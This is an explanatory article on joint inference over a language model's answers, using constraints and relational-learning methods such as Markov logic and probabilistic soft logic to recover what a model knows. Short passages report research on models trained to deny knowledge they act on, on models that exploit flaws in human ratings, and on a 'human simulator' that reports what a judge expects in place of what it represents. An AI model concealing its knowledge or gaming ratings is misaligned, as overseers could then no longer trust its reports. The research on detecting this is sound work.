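# Joint inference over a language model's answers as a way to elicit what it knows

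## What joint inference over a model's answers is

Joint inference (also called collective inference) over a language model's answers chooses the answers to many related questions together, by looking for the most probable set of answers that are consistent with each other. A language model is a program trained on a large body of writing to predict text. People usually ask it one question at a time, and its answers often conflict. Joint inference comes from statistical relational learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with linked data. People use it to try to recover what a model knows, including things that its ordinary answers get wrong.

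A model's answers to related questions can contradict each other. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model answered no when asked whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, reasoning that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern. When asked separately whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it again answered no, this time reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

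The two places do not share a latitude, so at least one of these answers is wrong. A reader without an atlas can't tell which from the contradiction alone, but how often the model repeats each answer is a further clue. Over 200 tries at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and only 63% of the time to the second, which is the one it got wrong. Joint inference largely consists of combining evidence about which answers contradict each other with evidence about how firmly the model gives each one.

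Contradictions like this have become less common, but they still occur. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs and counted a pair only if it met strict criteria, including an accuracy gap of at least 50 percentage points between the two versions. The rates ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Gu and Chen (2026) tested newer models on harder rewordings in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of 350 base questions correctly, but it answered all five versions of the question correctly in only 86.6% of cases. Raising its reasoning effort to high did not change the second figure. Consistency also depends on whether the questions share a conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models mostly give coherent probabilities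 within one dialogue, but that probabilities collected in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one.

### From single answers to a joint score

A *judgment* is the model's answer to one question, usually "true" or "false". Its *local score* is the probability that the model gives that answer when it is given only that question. A *constraint* is a rule about which judgments can be combined. A hard constraint forbids a combination, while a soft constraint only penalises it. The *constraint graph* has a point for every judgment and a link for every constraint between judgments.

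For example, the system in *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stores entries such as "a poodle is a dog", marked true with strength 0.9. It also stores rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", with a penalty of 0.8 for breaking the rule. Kassner and colleagues gathered 2,612 such rules and applied them to 85 animals and plants.

The joint score of a complete set of answers multiplies all of these numbers together:

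$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\prod_{i} f_i(y_i)\;\prod_{c} g_c(y_c)$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer to question $i$, and $f_i$ is its local score. Each $g_c$ is the factor for one constraint and depends only on $y_c$, the answers that the constraint links. The factor is 1 when those answers satisfy the constraint. When they violate it, the factor is 0 for a hard constraint and between 0 and 1 for a soft one. The constant $Z$ is the sum of the products over every possible set of answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

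*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) reports that a question-answering model called Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but also that a sparrow does not have feet. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that its local scores for "true" were 0.95 for "a sparrow is a bird", 0.90 for "a bird has feet" and 0.40 for "a sparrow has feet", and that a hard constraint forbids accepting the first two statements while rejecting the third.

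| A sparrow is a bird | Birds have feet | A sparrow has feet | Product of local scores | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.342 | 0.702 |
| true | true | false | 0.513 | 0 (forbidden) |
| true | false | true | 0.038 | 0.078 |
| true | false | false | 0.057 | 0.117 |
| false | true | true | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| false | true | false | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| false | false | true | 0.002 | 0.004 |
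| false | false | false | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Choosing the model's more probable answer to each question separately gives the forbidden set. Without that row, $Z$ is 0.487, and the highest-scoring set has all three statements true. This is the *most probable assignment*, the complete set of answers with the highest joint score. If the constraint were soft, this set would still score highest unless the factor for a violation rose above about two thirds, in which case the contradictory set would.

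The *marginal probability* of a single statement is the sum of the joint probabilities of all the rows in which it is true. For "a sparrow has feet" this is 0.82, up from a local score of 0.40. The same inference lowers the probabilities of the other two statements, although both are true. "A sparrow is a bird" falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and "birds have feet" falls from 0.90 to 0.79.

The most probable assignment and the marginals can disagree. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. In the most probable assignment, the first suspect is guilty. But every marginal is below one half, so anyone who judged each suspect separately by the marginals would acquit all three, contradicting the assumption that one is guilty.

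The factors $g_c$ can come from the model itself instead of written rules. In *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) place the questions in the model's input one after another, each with a proposed answer, and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each answer after the earlier questions and answers. With a single question this is ordinary prompting, but with many, the probabilities also reflect how well the answers fit together. The approach raised the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-Math model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 39 percentage points.

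### What a model says, what it has learned and what is true

A set of answers is *consistent* if it breaks none of the stated constraints, and *truthful* if it matches the facts, which a tester checks against labels withheld from the method. Consistency is easier to achieve than truthfulness. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would never contradict itself. A model that swapped north and south throughout would get every question about the Ajay River wrong and still satisfy the rule that two places cannot each lie south of the other. Gadetsky and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. When every question so far has the same answer, a model gives that answer a high probability for the next question too, and the search can settle on a single answer for everything unless something prevents it.

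Removing contradictions from a model's answers can also make them more accurate, but by a much smaller amount. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models bundles of related questions about a shared set of premises, used a logic solver to detect contradictions, and had the model revise the answers involved. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of bundles free of contradiction rose from 56% to 94%, while accuracy on the individual questions rose from 80% to 85%.

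What a model has learned is distinct from both what it says and what is true. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures what a model has learned by how often a scoring method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. It compares scores based only on the model's output probabilities with scores from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Across three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the classifier's scores did better by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

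They trained that classifier on labelled questions, so the result shows that the information was present, but not that it could be read without labels. The gap between what a model knows and what it says can also be deliberate. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact, such as that the user is female, while denying that they knew it.

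Joint inference mostly works from a model's answers and their probabilities, so it can recover something the model has learned only if that knowledge shows up in its answer to the question or to a related one. What the model has learned may also be false, since its training text contains many popular misconceptions.

### The hope and its two assumptions

The method is based on the hope that true answers are consistent with each other, while errors are scattered and contradict one another. True statements can't contradict each other, so correct constraints rule out only sets of answers that contain a mistake. But a contradiction can be resolved in several ways, and whether the method removes the error and keeps the true answers is an empirical question. It will tend to do so if wrong answers are usually isolated, with weak local scores and several better-supported answers that contradict them.

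Kassner and colleagues found that using a solver to make a model's answers more consistent also made them more accurate, whereas earlier attempts to train models to be consistent had brought little or no gain in accuracy. But they tested this in a controlled setting, with simple sentences about animals and plants and constraints supplied in advance.

The first assumption is that the constraints are correct. Some dogs have no tail, and if the rule that dogs have tails has too much weight, the solver will label such a dog as having a tail or as not being a dog. Kassner and colleagues therefore used soft rules, which the solver can violate at a penalty. They also treated neighbouring categories in a dictionary-like hierarchy as mutually exclusive, which they describe as an approximation.

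The other assumption is that the model's errors don't systematically agree with each other. If several wrong answers come from one misconception, they will agree and may outvote the truth. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in tests on chains of "in front of" and "behind", where weak models can acquire shared wrong answers that raise agreement. Sometimes the assumption is part of a method's mathematics. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) treats correct answers to neighbouring questions as evidence that a model really understands a fact, and its derivation assumes that, given such understanding, the neighbouring answers are independent. Asking each question in a separate prompt makes this more plausible, but any misconception the model has can still affect several answers.

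### Why this is not a majority vote

A more familiar technique asks one question many times and keeps the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as "self-consistency", a confusing name because it refers to agreement between repeated answers to the same question. Sampling 40 lines of reasoning per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The technique makes an assumption similar to the one above, that correct reasoning converges on one answer while mistakes lead to different ones.

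When a model's mistakes also converge, the vote selects a wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched in Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons, including from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on a set of competition mathematics problems. This did little overall harm to voting because the models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, but drawing more samples helps little on the problems they still get wrong.

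Joint inference can use a model's answers to other questions to correct an answer, while voting uses only repeated answers to the same question. In an example by Mitchell and colleagues, a model's most likely answer for the capital of Afghanistan is Tbilisi, and repeating the question may well produce Tbilisi again. The problem appears only when the model is also asked for the capital of Georgia, for which its most likely answer is Tbilisi too. A constraint that the two countries cannot share a capital then forces one answer to change. Because the model is more confident in Tbilisi for Georgia, the answer for Afghanistan changes to Kabul.

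Joint inference is not always the more accurate method. In the experiment by Salla and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 reached 86% accuracy with voting over 20 samples, one percentage point higher than with the solver's repairs, although only 63% of the voted bundles were free of contradiction. Voting took 2.75 times as long as plain answering, compared with 1.55 times for the repairs.

A variant still asks a single question but puts an irrelevant sentence in front of it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measured how much this changed the model's answers and found that stable answers were more often right. On simple arithmetic problems, this measure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 92% of the time, compared with 86% for agreement between repeated samples. On high-school statistics the figure was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Like voting, this method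 can't use a second question to correct the answer to the first.

### Why anyone wants labels without human supervision

Developers build a chatbot by first training a *base model* purely to predict the next piece of text. They then *post-train* it, using human demonstrations and ratings, to behave as an assistant. Post-training depends on people who can recognise a good answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) argues that this supervision becomes unreliable as tasks get harder, because models learn to copy mistakes in the demonstrations and exploit flaws in the ratings. The paper instead proposes to *elicit* a skill, which means drawing out something the base model has already learned. Its method searches for labels that fit together according to the model, then trains the model on those labels.

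In one test of the method, the task was to say which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. Training on labels that the method drew from the model, without any human labels, led to 80% accuracy, the same as training on the true answers. This result could be checked because the bloggers had stated their gender. The tasks that motivate the work would have no such record, so the case for trusting the method on them has to rest on how it performs on tasks where the answers are known.

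Wen and colleagues use base models. A technical reason to prefer them is that the joint score depends on the quality of the model's probabilities, which post-training can distort. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model draw random numbers and found that post-training had introduced a bias, which carried over into their joint sampling method. But base models are not more coherent as a result. In the experiment on reversed questions, a Llama base model contradicted itself on 3.25% of pairs, and a related post-trained model of the same size did so on 2.09%.

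The wider problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs give incomplete information is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the original formulation, which contrasts a "direct translator", a model that reports what it internally represents, with a "human simulator", a model that reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. If the judge's beliefs are mistaken but consistent, the simulator's answers will also be consistent, and constraints between the answers will not be enough to distinguish it from the translator.

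## What relational learning shows about when joint prediction helps

Starting in the late 1990s, researchers used joint inference to label web pages, scientific papers and genes. They usually had the true labels, so they could measure when predicting labels together reduced error.

A standard task in statistical relational learning is to sort the web pages of a university's computer science department into pages for students, faculty, courses and research projects. An ordinary classifier labels each page using only the words on it, but the links between pages also carry information about the labels. In *Discriminative Probabilistic Models for Relational Data*, Taskar, Abbeel and Koller (2002) found that course pages and research project pages almost never linked to each other, and that student pages linked mostly to course pages.

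*Autocorrelation* is the correlation between the labels of linked items. It is positive when linked items tend to share a label, as papers that cite each other tend to share a topic, and negative when their labels tend to differ. When it is near zero, knowing one item's label barely helps to predict its neighbours' labels.

The task has the same form as joint inference over a model's answers. Each page corresponds to a question, and the page's label corresponds to a judgment. The classifier based on the page's words supplies the local score, and each link acts as a soft constraint.

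### Computing the labels

A large network has too many combinations of labels to add up all their probabilities. *Classification in Networked Data* (Macskassy and Provost, 2007) points out that with about 400 unlabelled pages and two possible labels for each, the sum has more terms than there are atoms in the visible universe. Researchers therefore use approximate methods, commonly iterative classification, Gibbs sampling or loopy belief propagation.

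A small example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Pages A and B link to the same research group, so they probably have the same label. Based on their words alone, A has a 0.9 probability of being a student's page and B has a 0.4 probability. The factor connecting their labels is 0.8 if the labels match and 0.2 if they differ.

*Iterative classification* first gives each page its more probable label from the words alone, so A is "student" and B is "not student". It then relabels each page in turn, treating the current labels of its neighbours as correct. For B, "student" now scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and "not student" scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. This gives "student" a probability of 0.73, so B's label changes to "student". The method repeats these passes until no label changes or it reaches a set limit.

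*Gibbs sampling* makes the same kind of pass but draws each new label at random, using the probabilities just calculated. On some passes A becomes "not student", which lowers B's probability. The program discards the early passes, which still depend on the starting labels, and then counts how often each page has each label. These shares estimate the marginal probabilities. B's share would settle at about 0.65, the exact answer here. Iterative classification gave 0.73 because it treated A's label as certain.

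*Belief propagation* reaches 0.65 without any random draws. Each page sends every neighbour a message containing one number for each of the neighbour's possible labels. A's message to B is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for "student" and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 for "not student". B multiplies these by its own scores and rescales the results to add up to 1. When a page has several neighbours, its message to each one leaves out what that neighbour sent, so that evidence doesn't go straight back to its source.

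If the links form no loops, the result is exact. In a loop, evidence from a page can return to it, and the method then counts that evidence twice. People still use the method on networks with loops, where it is called *loopy* belief propagation. It often works, but the messages may never stop changing. Taskar and colleagues had this problem with the Wisconsin department's pages, which formed large, tightly connected loops. They stopped the program after a fixed number of rounds, and accuracy suffered.

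The choice of algorithm matters most when few labels are known in advance. Macskassy and Provost tested iterative classification, Gibbs sampling and *relaxation labelling*, which resembles iterative classification but passes on each neighbour's probabilities instead of a definite label. They used 12 data sets and gave the programs only the links and some of the true labels, not the text. The table shows how much each method reduced the error compared with always guessing the most common label.

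| Share of labels known | Relaxation labelling | Gibbs sampling | Iterative classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| 50% | 41% | 39% | 38% |
| 90% | 51% | 50% | 50% |

The three methods perform almost equally well when 90% of the labels are known. When only 10% are known, most neighbours' labels are guesses, and a method that treats those guesses as facts gains nothing on average.

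### Markov logic

Writing a separate constraint for every link would be tedious, so researchers developed languages in which one general rule produces many constraints. *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) introduced the best known of these, *Markov logic*. A Markov logic program is a list of logical rules, each with a weight. Two examples from the paper are "smoking causes cancer", with weight 1.5, and "if two people are friends, either both smoke or neither does", with weight 1.1.

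Given a list of people, the program applies each rule to every person or pair of people it could cover. Each such case is called a *grounding*. With 1,000 people, the rule about friends has a million groundings. The probability of a complete set of answers $x$ is

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\,n_i(x)\Big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of rule $i$ and $n_i(x)$ is the number of its groundings that hold in $x$. As before, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional smoker without cancer makes a set of answers $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times less probable, other things being equal.

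This is the joint score from the previous section in another notation. Breaking a rule once multiplies the score by $e^{-w}$, so a weight of zero has no effect and an infinite weight gives a hard constraint. In the sparrow example, the contradictory answers scored highest unless the factor for a violation was below about two thirds, which means a weight above about 0.4.

A conclusion about one pair of items can affect the conclusion about another pair when the pairs share something. Richardson and Domingos describe using Markov logic to find duplicate entries in a list of computer science papers. If two entries clearly refer to the same paper, but one gives the conference as "ICML" and the other as "MLC", the program can infer that both names refer to the same conference. This helps it match other entries that differ in the same way.

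Their main experiment tested the value of the weights by using rules written by volunteers to work out who advised whom in a university computer science department. Each system's score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the system ranks every real pair of adviser and student above every false one. The volunteers' rules scored 0.215 with learned weights and 0.059 without weights. The best system that did not use Markov logic scored 0.084. All of these scores are low, partly because the database was very incomplete.

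Adding more rules made the results worse. Richardson and Domingos also used a program called CLAUDIEN to find rules in the data. When they added its rules to the volunteers' and learned weights for all of them, the score fell to 0.152. When they had CLAUDIEN produce variations on the volunteers' rules and added those, it fell to 0.011. Having a language model write constraints in bulk could cause the same problem, since learning the weights did not keep bad rules from lowering the score.

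### Probabilistic soft logic

Finding the most probable assignment in Markov logic is hard in general, because the number of combinations doubles with each added true-or-false statement. This is a form of MaxSAT, and later sections describe solvers for it. *Probabilistic soft logic* avoids the difficulty by letting each statement take any value between 0 and 1. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) describes the method in full.

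A rule can then be partly broken. For the rule "if A and B, then C", the size of the violation is

$$\max(0,\; y_A+y_B-1-y_C)$$

With the sparrow's local scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, this comes to 0.45. If C rose to 0.85, it would be zero, and raising C further would make no difference. A function like this, which is flat up to a point and then rises, is called a *hinge*. The joint density over all the values is

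$$P(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_j w_j\,\max(\ell_j(y),0)^{p_j}\Big)$$

Each $\ell_j$ is a linear expression like the one above, $w_j$ is the weight of the rule, and $p_j$ is 1 or 2, depending on whether the user wants plain or squared penalties. The sum of the penalties is *convex*, so every local minimum is a global minimum. A program that keeps reducing the sum until it reaches a minimum will therefore find the lowest total penalty, however many rules there are.

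Plain and squared penalties can give different answers. In an example from Bach and colleagues, two statements can't both be true, and the evidence supports the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.6. With plain penalties, every split from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6 is equally good, including some that favour the less supported statement. Squared penalties give a single answer, 0.65 and 0.35.

Probabilistic soft logic chooses these values as a compromise that keeps the total penalty low. It doesn't add up the probabilities of the alternatives, so a value of 0.65 doesn't mean a 65% chance that a statement is true. If 0.9 and 0.6 were local scores and a hard constraint forbade accepting both statements, the marginal probabilities would be 0.78 and 0.13. The values can still be used to rank statements or decide which to accept.

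In exchange, the method is fast. Bach and colleagues generated artificial social networks with up to 66,000 people and nearly 400,000 rules and constraints. Their algorithm solved the largest in about 70 seconds, while a commercial solver took 37 minutes. They also compared accuracy on Cora, a collection of 2,708 machine-learning papers in seven categories. The rules encoded only the tendency of papers to share a category with the papers they cite. Probabilistic soft logic labelled 81.8% of the papers correctly, compared with 79.7% for the best Markov logic version. Neither system used the papers' text, so the comparison doesn't show how much citation links would improve a good text classifier.

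### Where joint prediction reduced error

Taskar and colleagues compared joint prediction with a text-based classifier. They used 1,341 pages from four computer science departments, training each system on three departments and testing it on the fourth. The classifier was a strong baseline because it used the words on each page, in the links that pointed to it, and in the headings above those links. Every joint model they tried still had a lower average error.

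One of these models connected the labels of pages that linked to each other. Another connected the labels of pages that appeared in the same list of links, because web pages often group their links. A professor's page, for example, may have one list of students and another of courses. The second model had fewer but more reliable constraints, and it did slightly better. A combination of the two was usually best, except on the Wisconsin pages, where belief propagation did not converge.

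*Why Collective Inference Improves Relational Classification*, by Jensen, Neville and Gallagher, is the most useful study of why joint prediction works. They compared how models using different information predicted where in a yeast cell each of 1,243 genes is active, out of 15 possible locations. The data included what each gene does and which genes' proteins interact.

| Information about each gene | Error |
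|---|---|
| Its own functions | 44.6% |
| Its own functions and those of its neighbours | 43.9% |
| The same, plus functions of genes two links away | 45.5% |
| Its own functions and its neighbours' locations, predicted jointly | 30.6% |
| All of its neighbours' functions and locations, predicted jointly | 33.7% |

Using neighbouring genes' functions hardly reduced the error, while using the genes' locations cut it by almost a third. Jensen and colleagues explain that a label, here a gene's location, summarises a lot of information compactly. A model that uses every function of every nearby gene needs a lot of data to learn reliably what each function indicates. A neighbour's location already reflects that neighbour's functions and, through its own neighbours, more distant parts of the network.

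They then used artificial data to vary the conditions one at a time. The stronger the autocorrelation, the more the joint model gained. When there was none, it did no worse than a model that ignored the links. The gain from repeated passes over the network shrank as more labels became available, because known neighbours leave less to infer.

The finding that joint prediction did no harm without autocorrelation depends on the model having learned the strength of the links from labelled examples, so that useless links could get little or no weight. A constraint written by hand, with a weight chosen by hand, keeps its influence even when it is useless, so it can make predictions worse.

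Macskassy and Provost tried to identify the student pages at the University of Texas by giving each page the average label of its neighbours, with no learning. When they linked pages that pointed to the same third page, the error was 82% lower than from always guessing the more common label. When they used the ordinary hyperlinks between pages, it was 23% higher. The method relies on linked pages sharing a label. This was true of the links through a third page but not of the ordinary hyperlinks, because students tend to link to their adviser or research group and seldom to each other.

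### Where it added little or nothing

In *Leveraging Network Structure to Infer Missing Values in Relational Data*, Gallagher and Eliassi-Rad (2007) chose four tasks without selecting for strong autocorrelation. The tasks were to identify politically neutral books from records of books bought together, executives and employees from emails at the energy company Enron, and study participants from mobile phone calls.

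| Task | Autocorrelation | Effect of joint inference |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral books | 0.17 | No gain, and sometimes a loss |
| Enron executives | 0.22 | No significant effect |
| Enron employees | 0.02 | A gain only with 10% of labels known |
| Study participants | −0.86 | A gain unless 90% of labels were known |

These effects are for models that used the attributes of each person or book and those of its neighbours. The only consistent gain came from the task with strong autocorrelation, which was negative, meaning that linked people tended to differ. The participants worked together and seldom phoned each other, and the data did not include calls between outsiders, so almost every call connected a participant to someone outside the study. A model that learned this pattern could use it, while a simple method that assumed linked people were alike did extremely badly.

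Gallagher and Eliassi-Rad suggest two reasons why autocorrelation may often be low. First, many interesting labels are rare. If only 5% of items have a label, most of their links will go to items without it. On a grid of 1,600 items, they confirmed that autocorrelation fell sharply as one label became rare. Second, networks may have too many links. When the researchers arranged the items in a line and added random links, raising the average number of neighbours from about two to about five, autocorrelation fell from 0.99 to around 0.3 because the uninformative links diluted the informative ones.

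They also found that simple facts about an item's position in the network, such as how many neighbours it has, usually helped more than joint inference did. Bayer, Nagel and Rendle (2015) took this idea further in *Graph Based Relational Features for Collective Classification* by counting the known labels one, two and three links away from each item. They gave these counts to an ordinary classifier, which labelled each item once and separately. On two collections of papers and one of films, features of this kind did about as well as joint methods. When they added the words of the papers, the ordinary classifier did better than Markov logic on both collections of papers.

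This suggests that part of what joint inference does in these tests is carry known labels across several links, which simple counting can also do. The benchmark gains are therefore weaker evidence for joint inference itself than they seem. Counting only helps when there are known labels to count, though, and a language model's answers usually come without them.

A comparison in Fast and Jensen's *Why Stacked Models Perform Effective Collective Classification* is closer to the situation with language models. They studied *stacking*, a method of Kou and Cohen's that labels the items in only two passes. One classifier labels every item from its own attributes, and a second then relabels each item using its attributes and the first classifier's guesses about its neighbours. Fast and Jensen tested stacking on papers, genes, films and web pages against a joint model that used 100 passes of Gibbs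 sampling. Stacking ranked the items significantly better on all four, though on the papers and genes the difference was too small to matter much.

The reason is how the two models were trained. The joint model learned from the true labels of each item's neighbours but had only guessed labels on new data, a problem that Fast and Jensen call "bait and switch". As a result, it relied too heavily on the neighbours' labels. The stacked model was trained on guessed labels, so it learned how much to rely on them. The difference was largest for the films, where neighbours' labels accounted for 58% of the joint model's decisions and 29% of the stacked model's. When a model relies heavily on neighbours' labels, one wrong label can also lead to others, as a later section discusses.

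For a language model, the right weight for a constraint depends on how reliable the model's answers are as well as on the rule itself. Setting the weight only by how often the rule holds in the real world repeats the joint model's mistake, because the rule is applied to the language model's answers, some of which are wrong.

### Training the parts separately or together

There are two broad ways to train a joint model. One is to train the parts first and connect them afterwards, so that joint inference happens only when the model is in use. The other is to run joint inference during training and adjust the weights until the joint answers match the true labels. The second method directly optimises what the user wants, which is accurate joint answers, but is slower and more complicated.

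Bach and colleagues compared methods of both kinds and found that neither was always better. *Pseudolikelihood* training adjusts the weights so that each true label is probable given all the other true labels, which requires no joint inference. *Large-margin* training repeatedly solves the whole joint problem and adjusts the weights to lower the score of whichever wrong answer currently scores too well. For the papers in Cora, pseudolikelihood gave 81.8% accuracy and large-margin training 78.9%. For predicting which users of the website Epinions trust each other, large-margin training did better for the Markov logic model, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.795 against 0.725, where guessing would give 0.5.

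Computing time can decide whether a joint method is practical. Richardson and Domingos first tried to train their adviser model by sampling complete sets of answers, but they estimated that this would take between 20 and 400 days, while training with pseudolikelihood took 16 minutes.

Most joint inference over a language model's answers is an extreme case of training the parts separately. The model's probabilities exist before anyone writes a constraint, and nobody adjusts them to work well together. An overconfident error can therefore outweigh several correct answers. Suppose the model accepts a false statement with a local score of 0.99, and hard constraints make it incompatible with several true statements that each have a local score of 0.8. With three true statements, keeping the false one still gives the higher joint score, so it takes four to overturn it. If the false statement's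 local score were 0.9, two would be enough.

### How far the comparison holds

The biggest difference between these experiments and inference over a language model's answers is that relational learners nearly always had some true labels. They used these labels to learn the strength of the links, and often kept some fixed while inferring the rest. In the yeast experiment, the error rose from 30.6% to 36.0% when Jensen and colleagues revealed only 10% of the locations instead of 90%. That is still well below the 44.6% error of the model that ignored neighbours' locations, but the joint model had learned its weights from 90% of the labels in both cases.

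The experiment by Taskar and colleagues is the closest match, because their system had no labels for the department it was tested on and used weights learned from three other departments. Someone working with a language model could likewise learn constraint weights from questions with known answers and apply them to questions without known answers. The weights might not be right for the new questions, which may be harder and which the model may answer less reliably.

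Another difference is that each web page has its own text, written by a different person, so a classifier that misclassifies one page may well classify its neighbours correctly. A language model's errors are more likely to share a cause.

The comparison favours language models in one respect, though, because logical constraints between their answers can be certain. Two places can't each lie south of the other, for example, whereas a citation only makes it more likely that two papers share a topic. Such logical constraints need no learned weight, and they hold even when both answers are wrong.

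The following questions can help decide whether a set of judgments resembles the cases where joint prediction worked. Answering several of them requires a small sample of questions with known answers, perhaps a hundred.

1. Do the constraints carry information about the answers? Check how often the *true* answers in the sample satisfy each kind of constraint, and compare this with how often randomly shuffled answers do. If the two figures are close, the constraint is like the links between Enron's employees and will add little.

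2. Do they point in the right direction? The hyperlinks at the University of Texas made predictions worse because the method assumed agreement where there was mostly disagreement. Constraints that say two answers "should be similar" need this check more than logical rules do.

3. Are there reliable answers next to doubtful ones? Joint inference needs something to correct and something to correct it with. If the local scores are all close to one half, or if the confident answers are wrong as often as the others, there is little for the constraints to work with.

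4. Are any of the answers known for certain? With only links to go on, joint methods gained almost nothing when 10% of labels were known and a great deal when 90% were. Fixing even a few answers from a trusted source gives the constraints something firm to spread.

5. Is one answer very rare? If 95% of the statements are true, most links from a false statement will lead to true ones, and rules that expect neighbours to agree will tend to turn the false ones true. Rules that forbid specific combinations are safer here.

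6. Do the weights allow for mistakes in the neighbouring answers? If there are enough labelled questions, learn the weights from the model's own answers to the neighbouring questions, as stacking does. Otherwise, try lower weights and see whether the results change much.

7. Does a simpler method do as well? The equivalent of stacking is to ask each question a second time, showing the model its first answers to the related questions. If that matches the joint result on the sample, there is no need for a solver.

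The animal facts in BeliefBank meet most of these conditions. The rules are mostly reliable, many apply to each animal, and the model is confident about some facts and unsure of others. The blog posts that Wen and colleagues used lack the links that relational learners relied on, because knowing which of two posts is by a man implies nothing about the next pair. Any connection between the labels has to come from similarities the model finds among the examples.

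## Choosing the questions and writing the constraints

Most sets of questions have more links between their answers than the blog post questions do and fewer than the animal fact questions do, so anyone using joint inference has to decide which questions to ask and which constraints to put between the answers.

### Six kinds of constraint

Most constraints between true-or-false judgments take one of six forms. In the formulas, $y$ is 1 if the answer is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and $y_{AB}$ is the value of $y$ for a comparison such as "A is higher than B".

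| Kind | Formula | Example | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $y_A + y_{\text{not }A} = 1$ | Exactly one of "a whale is a fish" and "a whale is not a fish" is true | 1 |
| Mutual exclusion | $y_A + y_B \le 1$ | "A whale is a fish" and "a whale is a mammal" are not both true | 0.42 |
| Implication | $y_A \le y_B$ | If a whale is a mammal, a whale has lungs | 0.42 |
| Equivalence | $y_A = y_B$ | "Whales are mammals" and "every whale is a mammal" have the same answer | 1 |
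| Transitivity | $y_{AB} + y_{BC} - 1 \le y_{AC}$ | If Everest is higher than K2 and K2 is higher than Mont Blanc, Everest is higher than Mont Blanc | 0.19 |
| Asymmetry | $y_{AB} + y_{BA} \le 1$ | If Everest is higher than K2, K2 is not higher than Everest | 0.42 |

The last column measures how hard a constraint is to satisfy by luck, using a measure from Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (a different Richardson from the one behind Markov logic). Coin-flip answers would satisfy a negation constraint half the time and a transitivity constraint seven times out of eight. A constraint's information is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. One transitivity constraint therefore catches few errors, but comparing 20 items produces 6,840 such constraints.

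"Exactly one" is easy to write by mistake where "at most one" is correct. "A whale is a fish" and "a whale is a bird" can't both be true, but both are false, so requiring one of them to be true would create an error. Similarly, requiring exactly one of a list of candidate answers to a question to be true is safe only if the list is sure to contain the right answer.

Negation constraints hold by definition, but they are risky to use because models handle negated questions badly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared models' answers to questions with their answers to negated versions that needed a different answer. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. The more confident the open models were in an answer, the less likely they were to change it, so both sides of a negation pair can have high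 local scores.

The wording of the negation matters too. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy varied between 67.6% and 71.4% across five ways of asking a positive question, but between 29.2% and 58.4% across negated versions. The worst wording was "does it not follow that…?", on which Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each dropped by at least 60 points. In everyday English, people who ask this often expect the answer yes, so a model may be interpreting the question the ordinary way.

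When the model's answers to a statement and its negation conflict, the model may only have mishandled the negation, and the solver may then change the answer that was right. It is worth testing several wordings on questions with known answers, or replacing the negated statement with a positive one that excludes the original.

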